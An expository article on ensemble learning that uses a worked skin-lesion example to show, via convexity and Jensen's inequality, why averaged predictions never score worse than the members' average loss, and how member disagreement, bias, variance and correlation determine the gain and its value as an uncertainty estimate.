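# Why averaging predictions never does worse than the average loss, and what disagreement in an ensemble says about uncertainty

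## Predictors, losses and two ways to use several models

In statistics and machine learning, an ensemble is a set of predictors that each make a prediction about a case, and its output is the average of those predictions. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, find early uses of ensembles in forecasting and decision theory in the 1960s and a burst of new methods in machine learning in the 1990s.

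Under many common ways of scoring predictions, an ensemble's averaged prediction never scores worse than its members do on average, however good or bad they are. The members' disagreement, meaning how far their predictions for one case spread around the average, can serve as a rough estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. Disagreement measures the errors that members do not share, which are the same errors that averaging removes. If every member makes an error in the same direction, averaging does not remove it and disagreement does not reveal it.

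### Scoring a prediction

A predictor is a function that takes an object, such as a photo or a text, and returns a label, which may be a category or a number (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). A neural network is a predictor with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples with known labels. Many predictors return a probability rather than just a label.

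Suppose a dermatologist runs a photograph of a skin lesion through three models, which give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that the lesion is malignant. The average is 0.6. Mattei and Garreau trained a small neural network for a similar real task, telling melanoma from benign keratosis, a harmless growth, in close-up images of skin.

A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction missed, so better predictions have smaller losses. The usual loss for numerical predictions is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. A temperature forecast that misses by one degree has a loss of 1, and one that misses by three degrees has a loss of 9. The same formula works for probabilities if the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. It is then called the Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation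 and forecast evaluation*, write as $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the outcome. If the lesion turns out to be malignant, the model that gave 0.9 has a Brier score of $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of an unskilled forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

Published Brier scores can be on different scales. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, sums the squared errors over all possible classes, which for a yes-or-no question gives exactly twice the figure above. The single-probability version is simpler for the lesion.

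The Brier score also encourages honest forecasts, because a forecaster expects the lowest score when she reports the probability she believes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. Suppose a doctor believes the chance of malignancy is 0.6. If she reports 0.6, she expects a score of $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$, which is worse. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

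Log loss is another proper scoring rule, and the one that most classification networks minimise in training. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the true outcome gives a loss of 0.11, 0.3 gives 1.20, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A predictor that gave the true outcome zero probability has an infinite loss. To keep its tables finite, *RCProb* treats any probability below $10^{-15}$ as $10^{-15}$, which caps the loss for one mistake at about 34.5. The single-probability Brier score for the same mistake is 1. Comparing forecasters by log loss therefore puts heavy weight on rare, confident mistakes.

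Classification error is cruder. It is 1 if the predicted class, the one with the highest probability, is wrong and 0 if it is right. People like this loss because its average over many cases is the share of mistakes, but it doesn't reflect confidence. If a lesion is malignant, predicted probabilities of malignancy of 0.51 and 0.99 both have a classification error of 0.

The choice between these losses matters. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even two proper scoring rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and that no amount of data will resolve the conflict.

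### Where the predictors come from

Using three models for one job can make sense because training is partly random, and running the same recipe twice usually gives two different predictors. A sampled predictor is one draw from the predictors that a recipe could have produced. The randomness can enter at several points.

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) describes a way to produce different predictors by varying the training data. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", draws $N$ cases at random with replacement from a training set of $N$ cases, so some appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this to get several slightly different training sets and trains a predictor on each. It then averages the predictors' outputs if they are numbers and takes a vote if they are classes. Breiman stressed that bagging needs an unstable procedure, one whose output changes a lot when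 the data change a little, such as decision trees or neural networks. It does little for the nearest-neighbour method, which is stable and answers a new case by looking up the most similar old ones.

A resampled training set contains on average only about 63% of the distinct cases in the original, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) note in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. In their experiments with neural networks, bagging made performance worse. They found resampling unnecessary. A network's training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so a new random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) is enough to produce a different network. They trained each network on all the data and averaged the resulting probabilities. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained this way, with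 the same design and data but different seeds. They recommended five networks as a default. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 to forecast El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, get many predictions from a single network instead. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which helps to stop the network from memorising chance patterns in the training data. It is normally turned off after training, but they leave it on, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They run the same input through the network repeatedly, with a new random selection of switched-off units (a dropout mask) each time, and average the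 results.

Their justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which puts a probability distribution on the possible predictors. The statistician begins with a prior, a distribution over the network's weights that does not depend on the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives most probability to the weights that fit the examples well and that the prior did not rule out. McAfee and Barnes describe each setting of the weights as "a subjective opinion" about the data, and the posterior as the measure of how much each opinion should count. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so researchers draw a limited number of settings by an approximate method, such as Monte Carlo dropout, and average their predictions. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) calls the result a Bayes ensemble.

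The predictors can also be people. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, asked 1,245 raters to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Individual non-experts were right 58.6% of the time. Simulated groups of eight non-experts, using the group's most common diagnosis, were right 68.5% of the time, about as often as a single expert. The groups voted on classes rather than averaging probabilities, so this result belongs with classification error. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, ran a similar simulation with general practitioners' independent diagnoses.

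### Picking one or averaging all

Alquier compares two simple ways to use a set of predictors, wherever they come from. One is to draw a predictor at random and use its prediction, and the other is to average all the predictions.

If three models are equally likely to be drawn, each model's loss comes up a third of the time, so the expected loss of the random draw is the mean of the three losses. This mean is the average loss, while the loss of the averaged prediction is the ensemble loss. The expectation is over the draw of the model, with the patient and the true diagnosis held fixed. Learning theorists call a predictor that makes a new random draw for every input a Gibbs classifier, and *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) gives the same formula for its expected loss.

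A developer who trains one network from one random seed and deploys it has picked a model at random, since another seed would have given a different network. A patient who sees whichever dermatologist is on duty has also picked a predictor at random. The average loss is what either can expect before the pick, so it is the natural baseline for the ensemble.

Here are both quantities for the invented lesion, on the assumption that it is malignant.

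| | Probability of malignancy | Squared error | Log loss | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Average loss | | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble loss | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0 |

A doctor who consults one of the models at random has an expected squared error of 0.22, while a doctor who averages their predictions has a squared error of 0.16. Model A alone would have done far better than either, but the doctor can't know that before the biopsy.

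The ensemble does better in every column. Squared error and log loss are convex, which means that between any two points on the graph of the loss as a function of the prediction, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. For any convex loss, the ensemble loss cannot exceed the average loss, whatever the predictions and outcome. Classification error is not convex, so the ensemble's better result there depends on the particular numbers in this example.

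### Knowing when a prediction is doubtful

A model can have a low average loss over thousands of patients and still misread one patient's lesion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that a patient who takes a medical test wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case. This matters because a doctor who knows that a prediction is uncertain can usually take another picture, ask a colleague or order a biopsy before deciding. Gal and Ghahramani give engineering examples, including a machine that sorts letters by postcode and a system in a nuclear power plant, where uncertain cases could go to a human.

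The probability that a single network assigns to its answer is a poor guide to this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other as "stone wall" with a probability of 88%.

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the process generating the outcomes. The toss of a fair coin is the standard example, since even a perfect model can only give heads a probability of one half.

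Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which predictor or process is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can find the meaning in a dictionary.

Epistemic uncertainty is especially important under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. This happens, for example, when a clinic uses a lesion model trained on one hospital's photographs but has a different camera, or patients of different ages and skin tones.

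Forecasters have long known this distinction. All models of El Niño do worse when they predict through the northern spring, and McAfee and Barnes warn against reading that as a fault in the models, because the ocean may hold less information about its future at that time of year. In that case more training data would not help much, though it would help a model trained on too few examples of the conditions it is predicting from.

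The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both, observes that measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce even the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part. A blood test or a second type of scan could do that for the lesion. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use each of the two words for several different mathematical quantities, so papers that appear to measure the same thing often do not. The dispute is still open. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which measures meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic measures did, the opposite of what most people would expect from the names.

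The distinction is still useful to the dermatologist as a rough guide. An average of 0.6 could come from three models that all give 0.6, or from models that give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Agreement on 0.6 suggests that the photograph does not settle the question and that she needs another kind of evidence. The wide spread suggests that the models have not learned to classify this kind of lesion, and that a specialist or a model with more training data might do better. Neither sign is conclusive, since three models trained on the same photographs can also agree because they all lacked the same examples.

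## Why the loss of the average cannot exceed the average loss

When the doctor averaged the three models' probabilities for the malignant lesion, the log loss was 0.511, while the expected loss from picking one model at random was 0.607. With a convex loss, the loss of the average prediction never exceeds the expected loss of a random pick. This follows from the shape of the loss curve, which two models are enough to show.

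### Two predictions and a chord

Models A and C gave the lesion probabilities of malignancy of 0.9 and 0.3. When log loss is plotted against the predicted probability, the curve drops steeply from infinity at a probability of 0 and flattens as it approaches a loss of zero at a probability of 1. Model A is a point on the curve at height 0.105, and model C is a point at height 1.204. The straight line joining them is called a chord. At the average prediction, 0.6, the chord's height is 0.655, the average of the two losses, and the curve's height is 0.511, the loss of the averaged prediction. The ensemble loss is lower than the average loss because the curve lies below the chord between the two points.

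A loss $L$ is convex if this never fails, wherever the two points are and however far along the chord one looks. In symbols, for any two predictions $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$L(ta + (1-t)b) \le t\,L(a) + (1-t)\,L(b).$$

The left side of the inequality is the height of the curve, and the right side is the height of the chord at the same point. Setting $t = 1/2$ gives the claim for an ensemble of two, so we only need to check that a given loss is convex.

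For squared error, the right side minus the left side is $t(1-t)(a-b)^2$, which is never negative. For log loss, the slope of the curve at probability $p$ is $-1/p$, which increases with $p$, and a curve whose slope never decreases cannot rise above its chords. Absolute error, the distance between prediction and outcome, has a V-shaped graph and is also convex. Mattei and Garreau add several others, including Huber's loss, which equals squared error for small misses and grows linearly for large ones.

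The average also has to be a possible prediction. This is true for the lesion models, because an average of probabilities is itself a probability. *When consensus choice dominates individualism* (Manski, 2010) gives a medical example where it is not true. A surgeon can repair a diseased organ or transplant a new one, but there is no option halfway between the two. A doctor prescribing exercise, however, can choose any intermediate intensity.

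Convexity also depends on the scale on which one averages. Before a network outputs a probability $p$, it usually computes a score such as the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can be any number. Log loss is convex on that scale too. Averaging the three models' log-odds gives a probability of 0.642 and a log loss of 0.443, again below their average loss of 0.607. Squared error is convex in the probability but not in the log-odds, so averaging log-odds can give a Brier score worse than the models' average.

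### Any number of predictions

For three predictions, we apply the same step twice. We first average the predictions of models B and C, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average, 0.45, has a log loss of 0.799, which is below their mean loss of 0.857. We then combine this 0.45 with model A's 0.9, with weight 2/3 on the pair and 1/3 on A, which gives 0.6, the average of all three. By convexity, the loss at 0.6 is at most $\tfrac13 \times 0.105 + \tfrac23 \times 0.799 = 0.567$. This is less than $\tfrac13 \times 0.105 + \tfrac23 \times 0.857 = 0.607$, the average loss of the three models. Each additional model takes one more step, so the argument works for any number of models.

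The weights do not have to be equal. If the doctor trusts model A most and gives the three models weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted prediction is 0.69 and its log loss is 0.371. This cannot exceed the average loss with the same weights, 0.447, which is the loss she would expect if she picked a model at random with those probabilities. A weighted ensemble can still do worse than the unweighted average loss of 0.607, and hers could easily have done so if she had put most of the weight on model C.

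A slightly different argument handles all these cases at once, along with ensembles that have infinitely many members. At any point inside the range of a convex curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, this line is the tangent. Draw it at the average prediction $m$ and call its slope $s$. Then for every prediction $p$,

$$L(p) \ge L(m) + s\,(p - m).$$

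Now average both sides over the members. The term $p - m$ averages to zero, because $m$ is the average of the predictions, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(p)] \ge L(m).$$

This is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. The average loss minus the ensemble loss is called the Jensen gap. For the lesion, the tangent at 0.6 has a slope of $-1.67$. Its heights at the three predictions are 0.011, 0.511 and 1.011, which average 0.511, the ensemble loss. The losses of A and C lie above this line, and the average distance over the three models, 0.096, is the Jensen gap. With more than two classes, each prediction is a list of probabilities and the line becomes a plane, but the steps are the same.

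Here $\mathbb{E}$ can be the mean over three models or the expectation over a whole distribution of predictors, such as a Bayesian posterior or all the networks that a training recipe could produce. The distribution must have a mean, and unbounded predictions may not have one. Mattei and Garreau give the example of predictions from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so adding members to such an ensemble never improves it. Probabilities always have a mean because they lie between 0 and 1.

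Breiman proved the squared-error case with ordinary algebra. Fix the input and its true outcome $y$, and let $f$ be the prediction of a model trained on a randomly drawn training set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(y - f)^2 = y^2 - 2y\,\mathbb{E}f + \mathbb{E}f^2 \ge y^2 - 2y\,\mathbb{E}f + (\mathbb{E}f)^2 = (y - \mathbb{E}f)^2.$$

The middle step uses the fact that the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, which is Jensen's inequality for $z^2$.

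### What the members can be like

This holds even if the members are strongly correlated, poorly trained or only guessing. Suppose three bad models give the malignant lesion probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 of being malignant. The ensemble's log loss is 2.93, which is lower than the members' average of 3.30 but still far worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always answering 50%.

The result also holds for any true outcome. If the original lesion turns out to be benign, models A, B and C have log losses of 2.303, 0.916 and 0.357, so model A is now the worst of the three instead of the best. The average loss is 1.192 and the ensemble loss is 0.916. The doctor therefore knows before the biopsy that the ensemble's loss will be no higher than the expected loss from picking one model at random.

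Because the inequality holds for each case separately, it also holds for the mean over any collection of cases. The cases don't need to resemble the training data, so it still holds under distribution shift. Developers can also use it to check their code. If an ensemble that averages probabilities has a higher log loss on a test set than the mean of its members' log losses, the code has a bug.

This guarantee, though, only compares the ensemble with the average loss of its own members. The ideal ensemble in Breiman's proof averages over models trained on fresh training sets, but in practice only one training set is available. Bagging approximates these fresh sets by resampling that one. Models trained on the resampled sets can be worse than a single model trained on all the original data, and averaging them may not make up the difference.

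Breiman showed this in a simulation of linear regression with 60 cases and 30 variables, in which a procedure chose the variables one at a time. He compared a single regression on all 60 cases with the average of 50 regressions on resampled data. When the regressions used only some of the variables, small changes in the data could change which ones the procedure chose, and averaging often reduced the error. Regressions on nearly all the variables were much more stable, and their average had a larger error than the single regression. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the single regression was not one of the 50 he averaged.

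### When averaging gains nothing

The loss of the average can equal the average loss. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its curve lies strictly below every chord except at the chord's two ends, they are equal only when every member with a positive weight makes the same prediction. The tangent at the average prediction touches such a curve only at that point, so any member with a positive weight that predicts something else has a loss strictly above the tangent, which makes the Jensen gap positive. Squared error is strictly convex, and so is log loss as a function of the probability given to the true outcome.

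When there are more than two classes, models can disagree without averaging reducing the log loss, because log loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose two models both give melanoma a probability of 0.6, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to benign keratosis and the other gives it to a common mole. If the lesion is a melanoma, both models and their average have a log loss of 0.511. Averaging would still lower the Brier score summed over all the classes.

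Absolute error is convex but not strictly convex, because its graph is a V with straight arms. Suppose three models forecast temperatures of 21, 23 and 25 degrees and the true temperature is 20. Their absolute errors are 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 3, and the averaged forecast of 23 also has an error of 3. The two are equal because all three forecasts are too high and so lie on the same arm of the V. If the true temperature is 22 instead, the forecasts fall on both sides of it. Their errors are 1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.67, while the averaged forecast has an error of 1.

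In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) say that two people's estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. The error of the averaged estimate is then smaller than the average of the two people's errors, even under absolute error. In their experiments, many people wrongly expected that averaging two estimates would be no more accurate than picking one of them at random. Fewer people made this mistake when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see.

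Probabilities for a yes-or-no question can never bracket the outcome, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and all the predictions lie on the same side of it. The lesion models have absolute errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.4, the same as the ensemble's absolute error. The ensemble's squared error, however, is lower than the models' average squared error, even though all three models err in the same direction.

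### Early versions of the argument

Manski traces the inequality to a 1950 paper by Hodges and Lehmann on randomised estimates, in which a statistician picks one of several estimates at random. Under a convex loss, using the average of the estimates instead gives an expected loss that is no higher. The same is true of using an ensemble instead of a randomly chosen model.

Mattei and Garreau suggest that Stone's 1961 work on decision theory was perhaps the first to connect the usefulness of ensembles with convexity. They also find the argument in several works from the 1990s. McNees (1992) and Breiman (1996) treated particular losses, while Perrone (1993) and George (1999) covered convex losses in general. In *Pulling It All Together*, a short report on a workshop about combining neural networks, Perrone lists mean squared error, cross-entropy and maximum likelihood estimation among the cases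 his result covers.

Forecasters were slower to take up this result. Manski quotes a 1989 review in which Clemen called the evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy "virtually unanimous". Manski observes that researchers then proposed various explanations for a pattern that follows from Jensen's inequality. McNees was an exception who complained that the literature ignored simple arithmetic. The arithmetic explains why an averaged forecast beats a typical forecaster, but it doesn't imply that the average beats the best one.

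### Adding members

So far we have compared an ensemble with a single member. A developer with five networks may also want to know whether a sixth would help. Mattei and Garreau answer this by applying convexity a second time.

Leave out each of the three lesion models in turn and average the other two. Models A and B give 0.75, A and C give 0.6, and B and C give 0.45. The average of these three numbers is 0.6, the same as the average of all three models. This works for any number $K$ of predictions. Each prediction appears in $K-1$ of the $K$ leave-one-out averages, with a weight of $1/(K-1)$ each time, so in the end they all count equally. Writing $\bar p_K$ for the average of all $K$ predictions and $\bar p_{-j}$ for the average without the $j$-th,

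$$\bar p_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar p_{-j}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L(\bar p_K) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L(\bar p_{-j}).$$

The second part applies Jensen's inequality with the smaller ensembles as the members. It means that, for any predictions, removing a member at random does not reduce the loss on average. For the lesion, the pairs have log losses of 0.288, 0.511 and 0.799, so a random pair has an expected loss of 0.532, compared with 0.607 for a random single model and 0.511 for all three together.

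Adding a particular member can still increase the loss. If a doctor starts with model A, then adds B and C, her log loss rises from 0.105 to 0.288 to 0.511. If she had started with C, then added B and A, it would have fallen from 1.204 to 0.799 to 0.511. She can't tell beforehand which will happen, and the guarantee applies to the average over the possible orders.

To turn this into a statement about growing an ensemble, Mattei and Garreau assume that the predictions are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Every leave-one-out ensemble then has the same expected loss as the ensemble of the first $K-1$ members, and the inequality becomes

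$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar p_K)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(\bar p_{K-1})].$$

If the models are exchangeable, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Networks trained independently from different random seeds are exchangeable. So are models taken from a fixed list in random order, and random order suits someone who doesn't know which model is best. Marshall and Proschan proved a version of this theorem in 1965 for an unrelated purpose, and Burda and colleagues rediscovered a similar one in 2016 while working on generative models. According to Mattei and Garreau, earlier results on ensembles covered only particular losses.

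Mattei and Garreau checked the theorem on their melanoma task. They used Monte Carlo dropout to produce the members and repeated the experiment 500 times. The ensemble's log loss on the test images fell as they added members, both for images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and for those it would get wrong.

### A third member that copies the first

Mattei and Garreau show that it is not enough to assume that all the members are equally good on average. Suppose a hospital has two models, trained independently by the same recipe, and buys a third that turns out to be a copy of the first. Individually, the three models have the same distribution of predictions, but their average is $(2p_1 + p_2)/3$, which gives the first model twice the weight of the second.

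The original average of two is halfway between this lopsided average and its mirror image:

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} = \frac12\left(\frac{2p_1 + p_2}{3} + \frac{p_1 + 2p_2}{3}\right).$$

The two lopsided averages have the same expected loss, because the two models come from the same recipe and swapping them changes nothing. By convexity, the even average has an expected loss no higher than theirs. So adding the hospital's third model does not improve the ensemble on average, and usually makes it worse.

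Suppose the loss is squared error and two models have independent errors with mean 0 and variance 1. Each model alone has an expected loss of 1, and their average has an expected loss of $1/2$. Adding a copy of one model to the average raises the expected loss to $(4 + 1)/9$, or about 0.56. Adding a third model instead, with an independent error of the same mean and variance, would lower it to about 0.33.

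The three models are not exchangeable, since the first and third always agree while the first and second usually don't. The leave-one-out inequality still holds. Removing a model at random leaves the original and its copy a third of the time, with an expected loss of 1, and otherwise leaves two independent models, with an expected loss of $1/2$. The mean is 0.67, which is worse than the 0.56 for all three models together. Dropping a random model would therefore raise the hospital's expected loss, even though dropping either the original or its copy would lower it.

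Exchangeability also fails for boosting, which trains each new model based on the ones before it, so their order matters. It fails too when the developer already knows that some models are much better than others. In both cases, Mattei and Garreau recommend a weighted average rather than the plain mean.

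## How large the gain is: disagreement, bias and variance

Convexity guarantees that the Jensen gap, the average loss minus the ensemble loss, is never negative, but the gap can be anything from zero to the full average loss. Under squared error, it equals the variance of the members' predictions around their average. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and it holds for any numerical predictions.

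### Squared error

Call the members' predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, their average $\bar p$ and the outcome $y$. A member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the outcome:

$$p_i - y = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - y).$$

Squaring this and taking the mean over the members gives

$$\frac1M\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 = \frac1M\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + (\bar p-y)^2 + 2(\bar p-y)\,\frac1M\sum_i (p_i-\bar p).$$

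The last sum is zero, because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging what is left,

$$\underbrace{(\bar p-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (p_i-y)^2}_{\text{average loss}} - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby called the last term the ambiguity, and the equation is now called the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) gives the same short proof for unequal weights, using weighted means throughout.

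The three lesion models gave probabilities of malignancy of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which deviate from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The squared deviations average 0.06. If the lesion is malignant, the average loss is 0.22 and the ensemble loss is 0.16. If it is benign, they are 0.42 and 0.36. The difference is 0.06 either way, because the outcome $y$ does not appear in the disagreement term. The doctor can therefore work out before the biopsy how much she gains by averaging, but not how good the averaged prediction is.

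Disagreement can be measured without labels, which is useful to developers because labelled cases are often harder to get than unlabelled ones. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, and held back some of the examples from each network to measure its error. They then subtracted the networks' disagreement from the average of these errors, and the result agreed well with the ensemble's true error. They also used this estimate to choose the members' weights, and noted that the best weight for a member can be zero if it is very inaccurate or too similar to the others.

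The disagreement is also a lower bound on the average loss, because the ensemble loss cannot be negative. The three models must therefore have an average squared error of at least 0.06 on this lesion. The disagreement does not give an upper bound. If all three models had given 0.6, their disagreement would be zero, but each would still have a squared error of 0.16 on a malignant lesion. A low variance, used as an estimate of uncertainty, therefore does not guarantee a small error.

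An ensemble can get worse as its models disagree more. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but they added the condition that the individual errors must not grow. Suppose model C gives the malignant lesion a probability of 0 instead of 0.3. The disagreement rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the average loss rises more, from 0.22 to 0.39, so the ensemble loss goes up from 0.16 to 0.25.

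Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) saw the same trade-off in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units disagreed more than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks did better because its members were so much better individually. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) report in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that training large networks to disagree more tends to make the ensemble worse.

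### Bias and variance

The same algebra works if we replace the mean over three particular models with the expectation over all the predictors that a training recipe could produce. The result is the bias-variance decomposition, which Geman and colleagues applied to neural networks in 1992. Let $f$ be the prediction of one network drawn at random and $\mu$ its expected value. Suppose also that a proportion $\pi$ of the lesions that look like this one are malignant. Then

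$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2 = \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu-\pi)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(f-\mu)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The noise is the loss of a forecaster who knows $\pi$ exactly, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The bias measures how far the recipe's average network is from the truth, and the variance measures how far individual networks scatter around that average. Many textbooks call the bias term the "squared bias", but Wood and colleagues prefer plain "bias" because similar decompositions for other losses contain no square.

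Suppose that 80% of such lesions are malignant and that the recipe produces networks whose predictions have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.06. The noise is 0.16, the bias 0.04 and the variance 0.06, so a single network has an expected loss of 0.26. Averaging three independent networks cuts the variance to 0.02 and the expected loss to 0.22. A huge ensemble of independent networks would bring the expected loss close to 0.20, but no lower. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because the networks on average underestimate the probability that such lesions are malignant.

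Averaging doesn't change the bias here because all the networks come from one recipe, and the average of many predictions with mean $\mu$ also has mean $\mu$. Mixing recipes can reduce the bias. If one network design predicts 0.9 on average for these lesions and another predicts 0.6, their biases are 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.025. An ensemble with equal numbers of each has a mean prediction of 0.75 and a bias of 0.0025. Wood and colleagues call the difference between the mean bias and the ensemble's bias the disparity of the ensemble. It is zero when all the members come from the same recipe, as they do in a deep ensemble.

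### Correlated members

Independent networks are an ideal case. Networks of one design that learn from the same photographs tend to make similar mistakes, so their predictions are correlated. Suppose that each of $M$ members has variance $v$ and that every pair has correlation $r$, which makes the covariance of each pair $rv$. The variance of their average is the sum of all these variances and covariances, divided by $M^2$. There are $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, so

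$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{Mv + M(M-1)\,rv}{M^2} = rv + \frac{(1-r)\,v}{M}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With $v = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, the average of ten members has a variance of $0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64$, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.6.

| Members | Variance if $r = 0$ | Variance if $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
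| 10 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.604 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.6 |

An ensemble of $M$ members achieves $1 - 1/M$ of the reduction that an unlimited ensemble would. That is half for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten. This helps explain why the usual default of five networks is reasonable, even though larger ensembles are better on average.

Ueda and Nakano showed in 1996 that, even when the members' variances and correlations differ, the ensemble's expected squared error, apart from noise, is its squared bias, plus $1/M$ times the members' average variance, plus $1 - 1/M$ times the average covariance between members. In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) treat how much the members of an ensemble that predicts numbers should differ as a trade-off between these three terms.

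The correlation formula also shows how much of the variance is visible to someone who looks at the members' predictions. Averaging reduces the variance from $v$ to $rv + (1-r)v/M$, so the expected gain is

$$(1-r)\,v\left(1-\frac1M\right).$$

By the ambiguity decomposition, this is also the expected disagreement among the members. For the ten members with $r = 0.6$, it is 0.36. The other 0.64 of the variance remains in the averaged prediction, and the spread of the members does not show it.

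### Seeds and training sets

The variance and the correlation $r$ both depend on what is allowed to vary, such as the training data or the random seed. A developer with one set of photographs can retrain the network with as many new random seeds as she likes. With the data fixed, networks trained from different seeds are independent, so $r$ is zero and a large enough ensemble removes almost all the variance that comes from the seeds.

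She could also imagine that the hospital had collected different photographs of different patients. Every network in her ensemble would then have learned from those instead, and all their predictions would have shifted together. Writing $T$ for the training set, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid T]\big)}_{\text{from the training set}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid T)\big]}_{\text{from the seeds}}.$$

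The part of the variance that comes from the training set is shared by all networks trained on it, so it equals their covariance, $rv$. In the example with $v = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, chance differences in which patients came to the hospital account for 0.6 of the variance, and the seeds account for the other 0.4, which is the only part a deep ensemble can average away.

A developer who estimates bias and variance by changing only the seeds will therefore get both wrong. She measures a variance of 0.4 instead of 1 and, on average, counts the missing 0.6 as bias. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two errors are always equal and opposite for squared error, log loss and a wider family of losses.

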